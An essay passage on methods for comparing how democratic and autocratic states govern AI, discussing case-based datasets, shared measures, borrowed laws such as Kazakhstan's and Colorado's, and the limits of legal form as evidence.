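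A better dataset could start from cases instead of texts. Researchers would record who ordered each known delay or withdrawal of a model, whether the company received written reasons, and what happened to anyone who challenged it. This would still favour open countries, because journalists have to learn of a case first. Apple's long wait in China became public partly because Apple is a large foreign company. A similar delay for a start-up in Chengdu would probably go unreported.

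### The case for shared categories

Using the same measures for all countries can reveal things that separate measures would hide. Liu and colleagues gave Chinese and American models the same political requests, which let them show how much more often the Chinese models refused. Shared measures can also reveal problems in democracies. One V-Dem indicator, which measures how widely leaders consult before making policy, worsened in 37 countries over the past decade, including the United States.

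Governments also borrow each other's laws, which gives outsiders a fair reason to compare the results. Kazakhstan copied most of the EU's ban on social scoring but left room for exceptions in other laws. Asking what those exceptions permit doesn't impose a foreign idea on Kazakhstan, because its own parliament chose the text. Democracies borrow from each other too. Huq describes how Colorado's 2024 AI law followed the EU in sorting systems by risk.

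The most serious objection to separate categories is that a government can dismiss criticism by calling its institutions unique. Orbán's government set up a Sovereignty Protection Office in 2023 that investigated journalists, academics and civil society groups with foreign funding and, according to Human Rights Watch, portrayed them as threats to the country. Domestic critics often want the same things as foreign ones. Wang Youhai, for instance, argues from within Chinese administrative law that courts should review filings.

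### What each side has to concede

Critics who reject democratic categories have to accept that some differences remain whatever words are used. A Chinese company whose model filing is stalled has no independent judge to appeal to, whether the procedure is called "record-keeping" or "licensing". These critics also have to explain why so many of the terms describe democracies poorly too. The American review is less voluntary in practice than its name suggests, and British police left a public record of their risk tool out of date for years.

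Legal form alone is very weak evidence of how a state governs AI. "Filing", "voluntary" and "risk-based" mean little until someone has checked what happens to a company that refuses to comply. People who use these categories also can't assume that an autocracy will be hostile to innovation, or that two autocracies will regulate alike. Where the necessary facts are secret, as they often are in Abu Dhabi and sometimes in Washington, researchers should leave that cell of a comparison table empty instead of filling it from the text of the law.
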